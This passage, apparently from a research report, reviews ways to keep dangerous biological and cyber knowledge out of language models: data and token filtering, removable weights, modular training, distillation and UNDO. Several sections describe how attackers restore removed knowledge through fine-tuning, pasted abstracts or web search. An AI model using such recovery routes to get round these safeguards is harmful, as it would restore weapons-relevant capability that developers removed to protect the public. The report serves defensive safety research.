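The breadth of the filter also matters. If a developer removes half the data, a fact that would have appeared a hundred times still appears fifty times, which may be enough for the model to learn it. Deep Ignorance dropped every document in the main training phase that contained a couple of suspicious terms. In the protein study, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but in the model with 650 million weights it reduced performance on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. Most of the benefit came from removing the most relevant data. Narrow filters also left the models' skill with other viral families largely intact, so a developer can't expect that removing a few well-known pathogens will weaken the model on others.

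Even a broad filter may miss short passages inside harmless documents. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scattered French phrases in its English training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. The experiments used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

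With document filtering, which removed medical documents from the training data, the largest models would have needed about 30 times as much computation to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. With token filtering, which replaced medical tokens with a blank marker, they would have needed more than 7,000 times as much. Models trained with token filtering scored around chance on medical exams, and they lost less biology knowledge than models trained with document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge.

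Token filtering also resisted fine-tuning better than document filtering did. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The tenfold advantage over other defences that O'Brien and colleagues found therefore can't be generalised to all filtering, because it depends on the filter, the subject and the defence it is compared with.

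Filtering held larger models back more in both the medical and the protein experiments, but size had opposite effects on recovery. Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training, while the larger protein models needed more. That may be because protein models of all sizes were trained on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. None of these experiments used models close to the size of the largest open ones, which have a trillion weights and may be better at working out missing facts from related ones.

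### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user pastes it into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breakers mostly failed even with the abstract, because circuit breakers interfere with how a model processes the subject as well as what it remembers.

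Combining the two defences therefore protects against more attacks than either does alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

Web search can also give a model the knowledge that was kept out of its training. For its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to browse because it had earlier found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues argue that when the answer is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for single facts but weaker for a task such as finding the mistake in a failed experiment, where a model that reads well could combine several papers that a novice would not understand.

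The weakness can be useful for a hosted model. A company could give vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers, while everyone else gets only the model, which lacks that knowledge.

### Why filtered models still need refusal training

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from answering questions about the removed subject, and its answers may be fluent but wrong. For example, one of Rathi and Radford's models generated an explanation that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

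Filtering also seems to work badly against behaviour that takes no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They reason that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any text. A model may also need to have seen toxic language to recognise and avoid it.

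A model ignorant of biological weapons might not know which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this using medicine as a harmless substitute, training their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

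Rathi and Radford think refusing was easy after token removal because the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was much worse at telling one unfamiliar subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to refuse questions about weapons but discuss vaccines could not rely on this easier refusal if the filter had removed both topics.

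### Knowledge that helps both attack and defence

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that making vaccines and making biological weapons require some of the same knowledge. A filter that catches nearly everything dangerous will also catch a lot that is useful. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Deep Ignorance filter found 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

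General tests may not detect this loss. A model can keep its scores in history, law and common sense while becoming much less useful to a virologist. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

Filtering is probably least promising against cyberattacks. A model finds flaws in programs mostly by reading code, an ordinary skill that few developers would remove from a model they hope to sell to programmers. The strongest evidence for filtering comes from biology and medicine, not from hacking, which is GLM-5.3's most worrying ability.

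### Storing the knowledge in weights that a developer can delete

A developer can train on dangerous text instead of discarding it, but confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights. Deleting those weights before release should leave a model much like one trained on filtered data, and the developer can keep the complete version for trusted users.

Shilov and colleagues do this with a method called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few weights in every layer for the dangerous subject and treat the training text in three ways:

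- Text labelled dangerous updates only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text labelled safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

The researchers tested the method by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and then counting the fine-tuning steps needed to restore that knowledge.

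| Method | Steps to restore biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Masking matched the stricter filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but training took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

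The method is attractive mainly because it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. Filtering lacks this protection because the model learns from every document the filter misses.

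Roland and colleagues developed a related method, GRAM, that adds a separate removable module for each subject. They trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing modules gave results close to those of five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much training. When only half of the data had labels, a model with modules removed predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%.

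GRAM worked about as well as filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights, but it was tested only against small attacks. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and say that a larger attack should recover some of the ability. They also haven't tested whether later training, such as refusal training, would disturb the separation between modules. For an open release, the developer has to delete the modules from the published file, because anyone who downloads them can switch them back on.

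### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who already has a finished model can't use filtering or removable weights, because both have to start before pre-training. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean, the model that started from random weights copied the English-only model's behaviour without acquiring any hidden Korean. This suggests that a developer could apply ordinary unlearning to a finished model, then train a new model to copy its outputs. Companies already use this kind of copying, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

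Lee and colleagues tested distillation, in which a new model is trained to copy an unlearned one, with three unlearning methods, including RMU. In every case, the new model relearned the forbidden skill more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had gone badly, as it had with RMU in arithmetic. There, accuracy on the skills the researchers wanted to keep fell to 62%, compared with 80% for the best method.

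Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The starting weights for the repair are

damaged weight = (1 − a) × unlearned weight + a × b × random number

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to erase, and b sets the size of the noise. For example, if a weight is 0.50, the random number is 0.20, a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. A larger a removes more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer.

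At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text, which avoids most of the work of building a filter. But Lee and colleagues tested it on small models, with relearning attacks of about 500 steps. For a leading model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, even 60% of the original computation would be very expensive. A developer would therefore be most likely to use UNDO when it already plans to distil the model into a smaller one.
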